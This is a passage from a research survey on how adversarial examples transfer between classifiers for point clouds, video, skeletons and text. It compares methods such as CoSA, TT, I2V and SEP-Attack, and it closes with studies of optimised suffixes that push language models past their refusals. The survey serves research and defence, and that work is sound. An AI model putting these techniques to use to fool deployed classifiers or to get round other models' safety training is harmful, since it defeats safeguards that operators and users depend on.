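| Attack | No transformation | Learned transformation |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 3.7% | 41.5% |
| 3D-Adv, in a version that adds points | 7.6% | 47.4% |
| GeoA, which tries to preserve curvature | 12.4% | 53.4% |
| Imperceptible Transfer Attack | 16.9% | 58.7% |

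The transformation raises the rate at which FGSM examples built on PointNet fool DGCNN from 0.6% to 34.5%. Liu and Hu describe their attack as targeted but define success as fooling the model, so these rates probably count any wrong label as a success.

Random transformations also improve transfer, though less than a learned one. On six pairs of classifiers, the Imperceptible Transfer Attack had an average success rate of 17% with no transformation, 32% with random changes to the whole object, 39% with random changes to each point and 58% with the learned transformation. Input transformations can therefore help a good deal outside images if they suit the data.

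### Results from 2025 and 2026

Three newer attacks perturb something more general than individual points.

*Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that different networks rely on much the same parts of an object, such as the nose, wings and tail of an airplane. The paper's attack, CFG, damages features in a middle layer of the surrogate, giving more weight to those that most affect the surrogate's decision. With DGCNN as the surrogate, the second layer worked best. Pang and colleagues suggest that the first layer has not yet learned the critical features, while later layers are too specific to the surrogate.

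*Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents MAT-Adv, which represents an object as 128 spheres that fill its interior. The attack shifts and resizes the spheres, then generates new surface points from them. At each step it ignores the changes to a random half of the spheres to reduce overfitting.

CoSA, by Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective*, describes an object as a mixture of five typical examples of its class, called prototypes. It works with the codes of an autoencoder:

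$$z' = (D + U\Gamma)\,\alpha$$

The columns of $D$ are the prototypes' codes, and $\alpha$ gives their proportions in the object. The attack shifts the prototypes along three shared directions, $U$, by amounts $\Gamma$, and the decoder turns the new code $z'$ into points. Most of the improvement in transfer comes from the prototypes. With PointNet as the surrogate and a budget of 0.18, perturbing the code freely gave an average transfer rate of 23%. Using prototypes raised it to 53%, and adding the shared directions raised it to 56%.

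Tang, Liu and colleagues compared attacks on ModelNet40 with PointNet, DGCNN, PCT and PointMamba. The success rates below are averages over the 12 pairs. The last column shows how much each attack distorts objects when PointNet is the surrogate, as a multiple of 3D-Adv's distortion:

| Attack | Budget 0.18 | Budget 0.45 | Distortion (Chamfer distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Adv | 3.0% | 3.0% | 1 |
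| KNN | 16.3% | 17.6% | 11 |
| AdvPC | 22.5% | 22.8% | 22 |
| MAT-Adv | 29.7% | 33.3% | not listed |
| CFG | 36.5% | 42.8% | 87 |
| CoSA | 51.0% | 55.0% | 43 |

With a budget of 0.18, CoSA's success rate ranges from 33% to 74%, and it is the best attack on 11 of the 12 pairs. Its exact lead is uncertain because Tang, Liu and colleagues probably copied some of CFG's transfer rates from Pang and colleagues, and the two groups may have used different objects or counted clean errors differently. The CFG rates match to the decimal on the three pairs that both groups report.

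CFG also looks better than AdvPC against other victims. In Pang and colleagues' own test, with PointNet, DGCNN and two versions of PointNet++, it averaged 53.1% at a budget of 0.18, compared with 30.8% for AdvPC.

On the real scans of ScanObjectNN, CoSA averages 69% at the same budget. Pang et al. and Tang, Gao et al. both attribute the higher rates on this dataset to classifiers that perform poorly on noisy and incomplete scans, so the result does not mean that the attack is better suited to real objects.

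Defences still stop many of these attacks. Adversarial training of the victim models cuts CoSA's average success rate from 56% to 26% with PointNet as the surrogate and a budget of 0.18. On another dataset, ShapeNet Part, IF-Defense removes stray points and rebuilds the shape, which cuts MAT-Adv's average success rate from 48% to 11% even at a budget of 0.45.

### Architecture, surface or distance

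Differences between architectures cannot fully explain why ordinary attacks fail to transfer. The two versions of PointNet++ differ mainly in how many scales they use to group points. Yet 3D-Adv examples built on the single-scale version fool the multi-scale one only 9.6% of the time, barely above its clean error of 8.5%. The rate in the other direction is 28.4%. CFG reaches 85% and 73% in the same two directions.

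Transfer success still depends on the victim's architecture. At a budget of 0.18, CFG fools the two PointNet++ victims 78% of the time on average, DGCNN 34% and PointNet 22%. Liu and Hu could fool PointNet directly with smaller perturbations than PointNet++ or DGCNN needed, so its low rate does not simply reflect greater robustness. PointNet may resist transferred examples because it processes each point separately and so overlooks some changes in local shape. Success also depends on the direction of transfer. CFG examples built on PointNet fool PointNet++ 73% to 81% of the time, but those built on PointNet++ fool PointNet only 18% of the time. Architectural similarity cannot account for this difference, because it is the same in both directions.

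Perturbations that leave the surface seem to be a smaller problem. Without a transformation, the Imperceptible Transfer Attack beats FGSM by 13 percentage points, although it moves the cloud's points less. (FGSM fooled PointNet only 67% of the time within the 0.02 limit but 100% of the time in the transfer test, so it must have exceeded the limit there.) The learned transformation raises FGSM's success rate by 38 percentage points without confining the cloud's points to their normals. CFG's results suggest the same. CFG moves points only along their normals, but without the term that targets critical features, its examples built on PointNet fool DGCNN at most 2.4% of the time.

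The measure of distance has a larger effect, partly because it determines how far the attack moves the points. Many attacks penalise the Chamfer distance, the average squared distance from each altered point to the nearest original point:

$$D_C(P', P) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p' \in P'} \min_{p \in P} \|p' - p\|_2^2$$

Suppose an object has points at 0 and 1 on a line, and the attacker moves the first to 0.9. It is now only 0.1 from the original point at 1, so the Chamfer distance is 0.005, whereas the average squared movement is 0.405. The earth mover's distance instead pairs the points one to one and adds up the distances within the pairs.

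Hamdi and colleagues compared several ways of limiting movement, with DGCNN as the surrogate. The transfer rates include clean errors:

| Limit on movement | Success on DGCNN | Average length of the perturbation | Transfer | Transfer with the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on earth mover's distance | 2.1% | 0.14 | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Penalty on Chamfer distance | 67.9% | 1.55 | 10.5% | 9.2% |
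| Penalty on Euclidean length | 99.2% | 1.53 | 23.2% | 29.9% |
| Fixed limit on Euclidean length | 99.8% | 1.45 | 23.5% | 33.3% |
| Fixed limit on each coordinate | 86.7% | 2.12 | 26.2% | 35.6% |

The success rates on DGCNN and the lengths are for attacks without the autoencoder. Under the first two penalties, the attack often fails on DGCNN itself, so part of the problem arises before transfer. With PointNet as the surrogate and no autoencoder, the attack always fooled PointNet, but the last four limits all gave a transfer rate of only about 9%. Changing the distance measure is therefore not enough with every surrogate.

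Penalties also explain why larger budgets often help little. 3D-Adv looks for a small perturbation that fools the surrogate, so it leaves most of its budget unused, much as SMART stops early on skeletons. Its average transfer rate stays at 3.0% when the budget rises from 0.18 to 0.45. Tang, Gao and colleagues instead weakened MAT-Adv's distance penalty tenfold when they raised the budget, and its average transfer rate on ModelNet10, a smaller set of objects, rose from 25% to 58%.

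CoSA transfers better than CFG with half the distortion, so transfer can improve without moving points further. But CoSA distorts objects 43 times as much as 3D-Adv does, and the comparison limits only the largest movement along each axis. Testing CoSA and 3D-Adv at the same Chamfer distance would show how much of the 48-point gap between them comes from a better choice of direction.

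## Video recognition

A video classifier takes a short clip and names the action in it, such as surfing or throwing a baseball. Each frame is an image, so the input has the pixel grid that methods such as DIM need, but like skeletal motion it also changes over time. The image methods mostly still work on video, so a time dimension alone does not make them fail. Momentum roughly doubles the success of the basic iterated attack on video, and attacks built only on image models fool some video classifiers about three-quarters of the time.

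### The frames that classifiers rely on

Most tests use Kinetics-400, with about 240,000 clips of 400 actions, and UCF-101, with 13,320 clips of 101 actions. The attacked models are usually three kinds of convolutional network whose filters span several frames as well as an area of the picture. Non-local networks (NL) relate distant frames directly. SlowFast processes the clip at a low and a high frame rate in parallel, and the temporal pyramid network (TPN) combines features from several layers to recognise fast and slow actions. Each kind is built on either ResNet-50 or ResNet-101, which gives six models, from NL-50 to TPN-101.

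Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, suggest that attacks transfer poorly between such models because each model relies on different temporal patterns. They could not display these patterns directly, so they compared which frames mattered most to each model. In one test, they blanked out one frame at a time, recorded how much the loss rose, and ranked the frames. They then measured how well two models' rankings agreed, using Spearman's rank correlation:

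$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{j} d_j^2}{T(T^2 - 1)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of frames and $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of frame $j$. Suppose one model ranks four frames 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 4, 2, 3, 1. The squared differences add up to 18, so $\rho$ is 1 − 108/60 = −0.8. Over 400 Kinetics clips, the correlations between the six models were low. A perturbation fitted to the timing that NL-101 relies on may therefore have little effect on SlowFast-101.

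The rankings may be partly noise, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so removing one may barely change the loss. Comparing two separately trained copies of one network would show how much agreement to expect, but Wei and colleagues did not do this.

*Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) gives more direct evidence that attacks exploit timing. It compares ordinary I-FGSM with two variants, one that adds the same perturbation to every frame and one that ignores the time dimension when computing the perturbation. Both variants fooled the classifier less often. The result does not show that different classifiers rely on different timing.

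### Averaging over shifts in time

Temporal translation (TT), the attack that Wei and colleagues propose, applies TIM's idea to time. It shifts the clip by up to $L$ frames in either direction, computes the gradient for each shifted clip, moves the gradients back into place and averages them:

$$g = \sum_{i=-L}^{L} w_i\, S_{-i}\left(\nabla L\left(f(S_i(x_t)), y\right)\right)$$

$S_i$ shifts the clip by $i$ frames, treating it as a loop, and larger shifts get smaller weights $w_i$. Unlike TIM, TT computes the gradient at every shift, so each step needs 15 gradients at the usual $L = 7$.

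Wei and colleagues used NL-101, SlowFast-101 and TPN-101 as surrogates and the other models as victims, with a budget of 16/255. They attacked one clip per action and chose only clips that all six models had classified correctly, so clean errors do not inflate these average success rates:

| Attack | Steps | UCF-101 | Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 33.6% | 40.6% |
| MI-FGSM with TT | 10 | 44.8% | 63.5% |
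| TIM | 1 | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| TIM with TT | 1 | 52.5% | 63.2% |

TT alone has an average attack success rate of 48.6% on UCF-101 and 61.6% on Kinetics. It raises I-FGSM's success rate by more than 30 percentage points on every victim model when the surrogate is NL-101 or SlowFast-101.

The gain depends on how the frames are moved, not just on the extra gradients. When Wei and colleagues moved frames to random positions instead of shifting the clip, the success rate with NL-101 as the surrogate fell from 65.6% to 58.1% for the one-step attack and from 43.4% to 23.3% for the ten-step attack.

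On video, one-step attacks generally transferred better than ten-step ones, which Wei and colleagues attribute to overfitting in a very large input space. On images, adding momentum was enough to make the iterated attack transfer better than the one-step attack, but on video, ten steps with momentum still scored 12 to 14 points lower than one step of TIM.

TT helped little with TPN-101 as the surrogate. In the one-step attack on SlowFast-101, it raised FGSM's success rate by less than one percentage point. Wei and colleagues conclude that TPN-101 is less sensitive to timing, but later results contradict this. Li, Ni and Pang (2025), in *Temporal Consistency Constrained Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Background Mixup for Action Recognition*, trained their own versions of the six models. With TPN-101 as the surrogate on Kinetics, TT's success rate averaged 60.6% on the NL and SlowFast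 models, compared with 13.7% for projected gradient descent (PGD), which is essentially I-FGSM.

### Attacks built on image models

An attacker may not need a video model at all. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, present I2V, which perturbs each frame separately using a network trained only on ImageNet. For frame $x^i$, it minimises

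$$\cos\left(F_l(x^i + \delta),\; F_l(x^i)\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where $F_l$ gives the features in a middle layer of the image network. The attack pushes the altered frame's features away from the original's, and it needs no label. It should transfer if image and video networks compute similar features, and Wei and colleagues found some similarity between the two on 400 Kinetics clips.

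Against the same six kinds of victim, I2V averages 62.0% on UCF-101 and 75.0% on Kinetics with ResNet-101, but only 35.8% and 55.3% with VGG-16. ResNet-101 probably does best of the single networks because all the victims are built around ResNets. Combining four image networks gives higher averages of 65.7% and 77.9%.

These results limit how much differing temporal patterns can explain. I2V uses no motion information, yet it often transfers better than attacks built on video models. Many actions can be guessed from a still picture (surfing, for example, usually happens on water), and an attacker can destroy that information frame by frame. The one clear exception was on Kinetics, where attacks built on TPN-101 and then fine-tuned for transfer beat I2V. Wei and colleagues suggest that Kinetics contains more motion information than UCF-101, and that image models miss this information.

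Kim, Son and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, add time to an attack built on image models. Their attack, BTC, makes one universal perturbation of 32 frames that the attacker can add to any video, repeating it if the video is longer. For frame $n$ of the perturbation, it minimises

$$\sum_{k} \cos\left(F(x + \eta_k), F(x + \delta_n)\right) + \sum_{j} \cos\left(F(x + \delta_n), F(x + \delta_{n+j})\right)$$

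The first sum pushes the features away from those of the original image, with random noise $\eta_k$ to reduce overfitting. The second makes the features differ between frames up to two positions apart, whereas in real videos these features are very similar.

Kim and colleagues also built universal perturbations with several image methods. These are average success rates on six Kinetics models with ResNet-101 as the surrogate. The models misclassify 28.6% of clean clips, and Kim and colleagues do not mention excluding those clips, so the last column estimates the share of correct answers each attack overturned:

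| Universal attack | Success rate | Correct answers overturned |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 54.4% | 36% |
| DIM | 55.9% | 38% |
| TIM | 57.7% | 41% |
| SIM | 63.8% | 49% |
| I2V | 65.9% | 52% |
| BTC | 79.3% | 71% |

The figures for DIM and TIM are nearly identical on four of the six victims, for two different surrogates, so some may be errors. On UCF-101, where the models misclassify fewer clean videos, BTC succeeds 52.0% of the time.

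### Results from 2025 and 2026

The attack by Li and colleagues, BMTC, mixes a faint background from another action into each frame, much as Admix adds a faint second image. It also encourages neighbouring frames to have similar gradients. The table compares it with earlier attacks. The first two columns average over convolutional victims of a different kind from any video surrogate, and the last covers four video transformers:

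| Attack | UCF-101 | Kinetics-400 | Kinetics-400, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 13.4% | 15.5% | – |
| TT | 48.8% | 62.8% | 42.4% |
| I2V with four image networks | 65.7% | 77.9% | 47.1% (later version) |
| BMTC | 66.3% | 75.7% | 65.3% |

BMTC clearly beats TT, but on convolutional victims it only matches the four-network version of I2V from 2021. Li and colleagues' main comparison on those victims instead runs I2V with each of four image networks separately and averages the results, which gives 60.7% on Kinetics. BMTC's main advantage is on transformers, where I2V no longer benefits from sharing a ResNet design with its victims.

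BMTC may also use information that a pure transfer attack would not have. It chooses backgrounds partly by a reward for fooling three "black-box target models", and Li and colleagues do not say whether these are separate from the victim models. If they are the three convolutional victims, the transformer results are the fairer test of transfer.

Mixing in backgrounds accounts for much of the gain, raising PGD's average on UCF-101 from 13.4% to 49.8% without the other changes to the loss. Removing the term that aligns neighbouring frames' gradients lowers the full attack from 66.3% to 55.5%. There is no agreement yet on how an attack should treat time. BTC improves transfer by making neighbouring frames' features less alike, BMTC does so by making their gradients more alike, and *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) targets features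 that stay constant over time.

In *VCR-Bench*, Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) point out that video results are hard to compare because researchers sample frames, set budgets and combine clip predictions differently. Their benchmark includes 30 classifiers and 14 attacks, but its published results are for attacks made directly on each classifier, so video still lacks a transfer benchmark like the one for images.

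Other recent attacks exploit public video encoders that developers reuse in their own systems. In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) attacked action detectors, which identify actions and when they start and end. They built adversarial examples on the public encoder VideoMAE, with a budget of 8/255 and four steps, and tested them on AdaTAD, a detector that uses a fine-tuned copy of that encoder. AdaTAD's detection score was 53.2% on clean videos. I-FGSM lowered it to 21.1%, and MI-FGSM, DIM and SIM lowered it to between 19% and 21%. TIM and BSR were less effective, lowering it to 30.1% and 52.5% respectively. Lu and colleagues' own attack, TVA, lowered it to 4.1% when used with momentum.

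BSR almost completely failed here, although it is one of the best input transformations on images. These attacks maximise the difference between the encoder's outputs for the original and altered videos. Shuffling blocks may by itself change the output so much that the gradient has little to do with the perturbation.

The image methods also help little when the victim contains the surrogate's encoder, since an attack can then exploit even the encoder's quirks. On Video-LLaVA, a model that answers questions about videos, I-FGSM built on its encoder succeeded 29.5% of the time over 20 tasks. Momentum lowered this to 25.8%, and DIM, TIM, SIM and BSR to between 15.8% and 24.6%. TVA reached 42.1%. With a different public encoder and a budget of 16/255, TVA changed 48.8% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct answers about actions and 33.3% of GPT-5 mini's.

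Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, use the image-language model BLIP-2 as a surrogate and report average success rates of about 58% on two sets of questions about videos. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) targets models that describe driving scenes. It measures success by how far the meaning of the description changes, so its results are not directly comparable with the success rates above.

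### Comparison with skeletal motion

Before any improvement, the basic iterated attack has almost the same average success rate on images, video and skeletons:

| Attack | Images | Video, UCF-101 | Video, Kinetics-400 | Skeletons, NTU60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM or PGD | 19.6% | 17.6% | 18.0% | 18.9% |
| MI-FGSM | 34.3% | 33.6% | 40.6% | 20.8% |

Momentum adds 16 to 23 points on video, 15 on images and 2 on skeletons. The video gains are approximate because the PGD rates come from Li and colleagues and the MI-FGSM rates from Wei and colleagues, and the two groups used different trained models. However, both groups used ten steps and the same budget, and their averages for TT differ by less than five points. A time dimension alone therefore does not make momentum fail.

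Time could still matter more for skeletons than for video, because a skeleton recogniser has only poses and movement, while a video classifier can also use the background and objects. If two skeleton recognisers rely on different temporal patterns, they share fewer other features that an attack could exploit. Averaging over time-shifted copies of a motion would be a natural test, since TASAR's motion gradient only blends the gradients of neighbouring frames.

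This comparison doesn't show why the gains on skeletons are weak, because the video and skeleton experiments differ in too many other ways. A clip of 32 colour frames at 224 by 224 pixels has about 4.8 million values, while a skeleton motion has 4,500. The skeleton attacks ran for 200 steps, and their victim models were mostly graph networks, whereas the six usual video victims are all built around ResNets.

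Increasing only the perturbation budget raises BMTC's average success rate on UCF-101 from 5% at 4/255 to 31% at 8/255, 66% at 16/255 and 94% at 32/255. No one has established which of these budgets corresponds to a budget of 0.01 on joint positions.

A fairer test would attack the same recorded actions as colour video and as skeletons. NTU60 includes both, so researchers could train pixel and skeleton recognisers on the same clips and run the same attacks on each. They could also make the budgets comparable by changing only pixels. *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation* (2026) already alters video frames before software extracts the pose, then measures the effect on a recogniser that receives only the extracted joints. That attack relies on feedback from the pose estimator, so a transfer version would have to use a surrogate estimator.

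## Text classifiers and language models

An attacker can slightly change the numbers that make up images, sound and joint positions, but cannot change a word by a similarly small amount. Image methods therefore need substantial changes before they can attack text. Adversarial text can still transfer well. One list of word swaps, prepared in advance, fooled dozens of classifiers most of the time.

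### Why a small step has no meaning

A text classifier splits its input into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and looks up a vector for each one, called an embedding. An attacker can compute an FGSM step from the gradient of the loss with respect to these embeddings. But *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) points out that only a finite number of vectors correspond to tokens. The step almost always produces a vector that matches none of them.

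Rounding FGSM's result to the nearest word works poorly. *TextBugger* (2018) tested this version of FGSM on three sentiment classifiers with full access to each, and it succeeded only 25% to 41% of the time. TextBugger's own attack, which alters letters and words, succeeded 80% to 95% of the time. Rounding may not be the only problem, since one-step FGSM also fooled its own surrogate only 49% of the time in the image benchmark. In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (2017), FGSM changed the predicted label but also made the text unreadable.

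The perturbation budget also needs a new definition for text. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues point out that adding the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) describes attacks that aim to preserve meaning and grammar and to avoid arousing suspicion. In practice, attackers often replace words only with synonyms of the same part of speech and limit the share of words they change.

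Such rules can leave an attacker few options. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) allowed one or two swaps between closely related words in short film reviews, and found adversarial examples for only 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. In a separate news-classification task, changing up to 10% of the characters fooled a character-based model more than 90% of the time.

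### Ranking word swaps with the gradient

Although the gradient cannot produce a new word, it can rank existing ones. The fast gradient projection method (FGPM), by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, estimates how much the loss $L$ would rise if $\hat{w}$ replaced $w$:

$$L(\hat{w}) - L(w) \approx (\hat{w} - w) \cdot \nabla_w L$$

Here $w$ and $\hat{w}$ stand for the two words' embeddings. Suppose a classifier correctly labels "The plot is dull" as negative, embeddings have only two values, and the gradient at "dull" is (0.6, −0.4):

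| Replacement for "dull" | Difference from "dull" | Estimated change in loss | Distance from "dull" |
|---|---|---|---|
| tedious | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.06 − 0.08 = −0.02 | 0.22 |
| flat | (−0.2, −0.3) | −0.12 + 0.12 = 0 | 0.36 |
| slow | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22 | 0.32 |
| gripping | (0.9, −0.8) | 0.54 + 0.32 = 0.86 | 1.20 |

Replacing "dull" with "gripping" would raise the loss most, but it would reverse the meaning. FGPM accepts only words within a distance of 0.5 of the original, using embeddings adjusted to keep antonyms apart, so it would choose "slow". A signed step of 0.1 would move the embedding of "dull" by (0.1, −0.1). The nearest word would still be "dull", so rounding would undo the step.

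FGPM makes the swap with the highest estimate anywhere in the text, computes a new gradient and repeats, much as I-FGSM does with pixels. The estimate is rough because replacing a word is not a small step, but it is fast because one backward pass ranks every possible swap, whereas exact measurement takes one forward pass per swap. Wang, Yang and colleagues report that FGPM is about 20 times faster than the fastest earlier text attack and transfers about as well as the best ones. FGPM stops as soon as it fools the surrogate, which may limit transfer, as early stopping probably did for SMART on skeletons.

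### Counterparts of the image methods

Guo and colleagues' attack, GBDA, brings text closer to the continuous setting of gradient methods. It gives each position in the text a probability $\pi_j$ for every token $j$ in the vocabulary and feeds the model a mixture of embeddings:

$$e(\pi) = \sum_j \pi_j \, e(j)$$

The probability at a position might start almost entirely on "dull" and shift gradually towards "slow". The attack adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent, with penalties for unnatural wording and changed meaning, then draws real tokens from them. Like most of the point-cloud attacks, it uses the Adam optimiser, but Guo and colleagues did not measure how much Adam's averaging of gradients helps.

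BERT is a transformer pretrained on large amounts of text. Adversarial examples built on GPT-2, an early language model, cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 8.8% on news topics and from 97.3% to 2.6% on Yelp reviews. This was not a pure transfer attack, because the attacker used the victim's outputs to choose which version of each text to keep. The attacker could try up to 1,000 versions of each text on the victim, and needed 107 on average for news and 43 for reviews. Weakening the penalty for changed meaning improved transfer, as a larger perturbation budget does on images.

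Paraphrases and synonym swaps are the text counterparts of input transformations on images, but attackers mostly use them to write the adversarial text itself. *destroR* (2025), for example, attacks Bangla sentiment classifiers by paraphrasing sentences or translating them into another language and back. Averaging gradients over paraphrases would be harder than averaging over shifted images, because a paraphrase can change the number and order of the words, and the gradient at its fifth word may then have no counterpart in the original. Synonym swaps would avoid this problem because they keep the number and order of words the same.

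Ensemble attacks have a similar problem when models split text into different tokens, because the models' gradients do not correspond token for token. Attacks that swap whole words avoid this by giving the same altered sentence to every model and combining the models' scores.

### What affects transfer between classifiers

The largest of these studies of transfer between text classifiers is *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* by Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020). They trained 63 models to classify news articles from AG News and film reviews from the MR collection. The models, which included convolutional networks (CNNs), recurrent networks (LSTMs) and the BERT family, differed in architecture, tokenisation, word embeddings and number of layers.

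PWWS and GA both replace words with synonyms. PWWS chooses swaps greedily, while GA evolves a population of altered texts. Both use the surrogate's scores, not its gradients. For each surrogate, Yuan and colleagues tested 500 examples that had fooled it, so their transfer rates exclude attacks that failed on the surrogate.

They also measured transfer between two copies of each model that differed only in their random starting weights. The table shows how many percentage points transfer fell below that baseline when one factor changed:

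| What differs | AG News, PWWS | AG News, GA | MR, PWWS | MR, GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Embeddings | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Tokenisation has the largest effect in every column, but that effect is six to ten times larger with PWWS than with GA. How much these differences protect a victim therefore depends heavily on the attack.

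On AG News, adversarial examples built on a word-based model with the PWWS attack fooled other word-based models with different embeddings 39% to 49% of the time, but character-based models only about 22% of the time. A likely reason is that "flaw" and "flaws" share four letters in a character-based model's input, while a word-based model looks up a separate vector for each.

The architecture results, also for AG News and PWWS, are lopsided:

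| Surrogate | LSTM victims | CNN victims | BERT-family victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| CNN | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

BERT models resist adversarial examples built on the older networks, but examples built on BERT models fool those networks about 35% of the time. Vision transformers show a similar asymmetry with convolutional networks. Yuan and colleagues suggest that BERT models spread their attention over more words, so changing a few has less effect. BERT's tokenisation and pretraining also differ from those of the older networks, so the table does not isolate the effect of architecture.

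However, attacks built on an LSTM can transfer to BERT. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), phrases optimised to fool an LSTM on any review lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy by 14% to 51%.

### From an ensemble to a list of swaps

Yuan and colleagues next looked for a small ensemble $S$ whose examples would transfer to the whole pool of models $T$. If $r(s,t,a)$ is the transfer rate from model $s$ to model $t$ under attack $a$, they scored each ensemble by

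$$f(S) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\; \max_{s \in S,\, s \ne t}\; \min_a r(s,t,a)$$

Each victim's score therefore comes only from the surrogate that transfers to it best. Suppose surrogate A reaches 40% on one victim and 20% on another, while B reaches 25% and 35%. Together they score (40 + 35)/2 = 37.5%, more than the 30% that each scores alone, because each transfers better to a different victim.

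Attacks built on ensembles found by a genetic algorithm usually transferred better than attacks built on ensembles chosen by a senior researcher. Adding models beyond six brought diminishing gains.

They then used a six-model ensemble to find general rules for replacing words. For every training text with label $y$ and every permitted swap, they measured how much the swap lowered the ensemble's logit for $y$ and raised the others. Each swap's score was the average of this effect over all texts. To attack a new text, the attacker applies the highest-scoring swaps until reaching the limit on replaced words, here 30%, without computing gradients, making queries or running a surrogate.

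A second set of rules used no model at all. It ranked swaps by how strongly each word was associated with each label in the training data. These are the success rates:

| Attack | AG News, all 63 models | AG News, BERT | MR, all 63 models | MR, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from the ensemble | 69.0% | 33.0% | 87.7% | 58.3% |
| Rules from word associations | 39.6% | 19.7% | 79.0% | 45.1% |
| PWWS, querying the victim | 69.1% | 33.2% | 92.0% | 78.5% |
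| GA, querying the victim | 82.4% | 65.5% | 95.8% | 92.8% |

On AG News, the ensemble's rules match PWWS, which needs about 176 queries per text. The 63 models include the six used to make the rules, but this can inflate the averages only slightly. The rules also fooled three unseen models 68% to 74% of the time on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

The success of the word-association rules is good evidence that text models share weaknesses because they learn from the same data. In the MR training data, for instance, "toilet" is associated only with negative reviews and "bathroom" only with positive ones. A model can learn this coincidence as a real difference in sentiment. Such associations resemble the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues proposed for images.

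Some of the successful attacks may change the meaning of the text. Yuan and colleagues took synonyms from a dictionary-like database and did not check whether each fitted its context, because doing so would have removed about 65% of the candidates. In their published examples, "President Bush" becomes "Chairman Bush" and "Nortel Networks" becomes "Nortel Web".

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, use four surrogates and vary the weight of each to produce different versions of a text. Their attack first changes more words than the limit allows, then restores those that contribute least. It tries up to ten versions on the victim and succeeds if any of them works. These are the success rates on BERT:

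| Attack | MR | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier ensemble attack | 19.1% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 37.4% |
| Yuan and colleagues' rules | 38.0% | 22.4% | 42.7% | 25.9% |
| SEP-Attack | 70.2% | 58.8% | 93.0% | 99.1% |

Allowing ten attempts greatly increases the success rate. If each version had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten tries would reach the 58.8% reported for AG News. The versions are probably not independent, so the single-attempt rate may be higher than 8.5%, but the main results do not include that rate.

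Review length may help explain the near-perfect result on IMDB. Its film reviews average 216 words, compared with 32 in MR. If the limit of 0.15 refers to the share of words changed, an attacker can change about 32 words in an average IMDB review but fewer than five in an average MR review.

SEP-Attack also tests the flatness idea from image attacks. It replaces some of the changed words with close synonyms and favors texts that still lower the surrogates' confidence afterward. This barely raises success on AG News, from 58.4% to 58.8%. For Yelp, the ablation lists a rise from 92.7% to 99.1%, but the main results give 93.0% for Yelp and 99.1% for IMDB, so the real gain is probably 0.3 points. The method uses flatness only to choose among finished texts, so using it to guide the search might still work better.

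On 100 Yelp reviews, SEP-Attack fooled Alibaba Cloud's sentiment service 64.1% of the time and Google Cloud's 75.3%. It also worked on three older language models used as classifiers (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5), with success rates of 32% to 42% on AG News and 64% to 73% on Yelp. Adversarial training of BERT reduced the attack's success rate from 58.8% to 33.3% on AG News, but only from 99.1% to 85.4% on IMDB.

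Researchers have also begun to consider transfer between tasks. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) describes attacking models that produce free text, such as summarisers, with examples built on a classifier.

### Optimised text and large language models

Researchers have also used gradients to find text that makes a language model answer requests it would normally refuse. How well such text works on other models varies widely. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found no consistent transfer among 13 open models, not even between two sizes of Llama 2. Models trained for safety on preferences between answers were especially resistant. The attack often failed even on the model used to optimise the text, so part of the problem arose before transfer.

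Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, did find transfer, but it depended on the models, the request and the particular suffix. Suffixes optimised on a Llama 3.2 model also worked better on a Qwen 2.5 model than the reverse. Both studies focused on open models with at most 13 billion weights, all released by 2024, so their results may not hold for current systems.

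## Vision-language models

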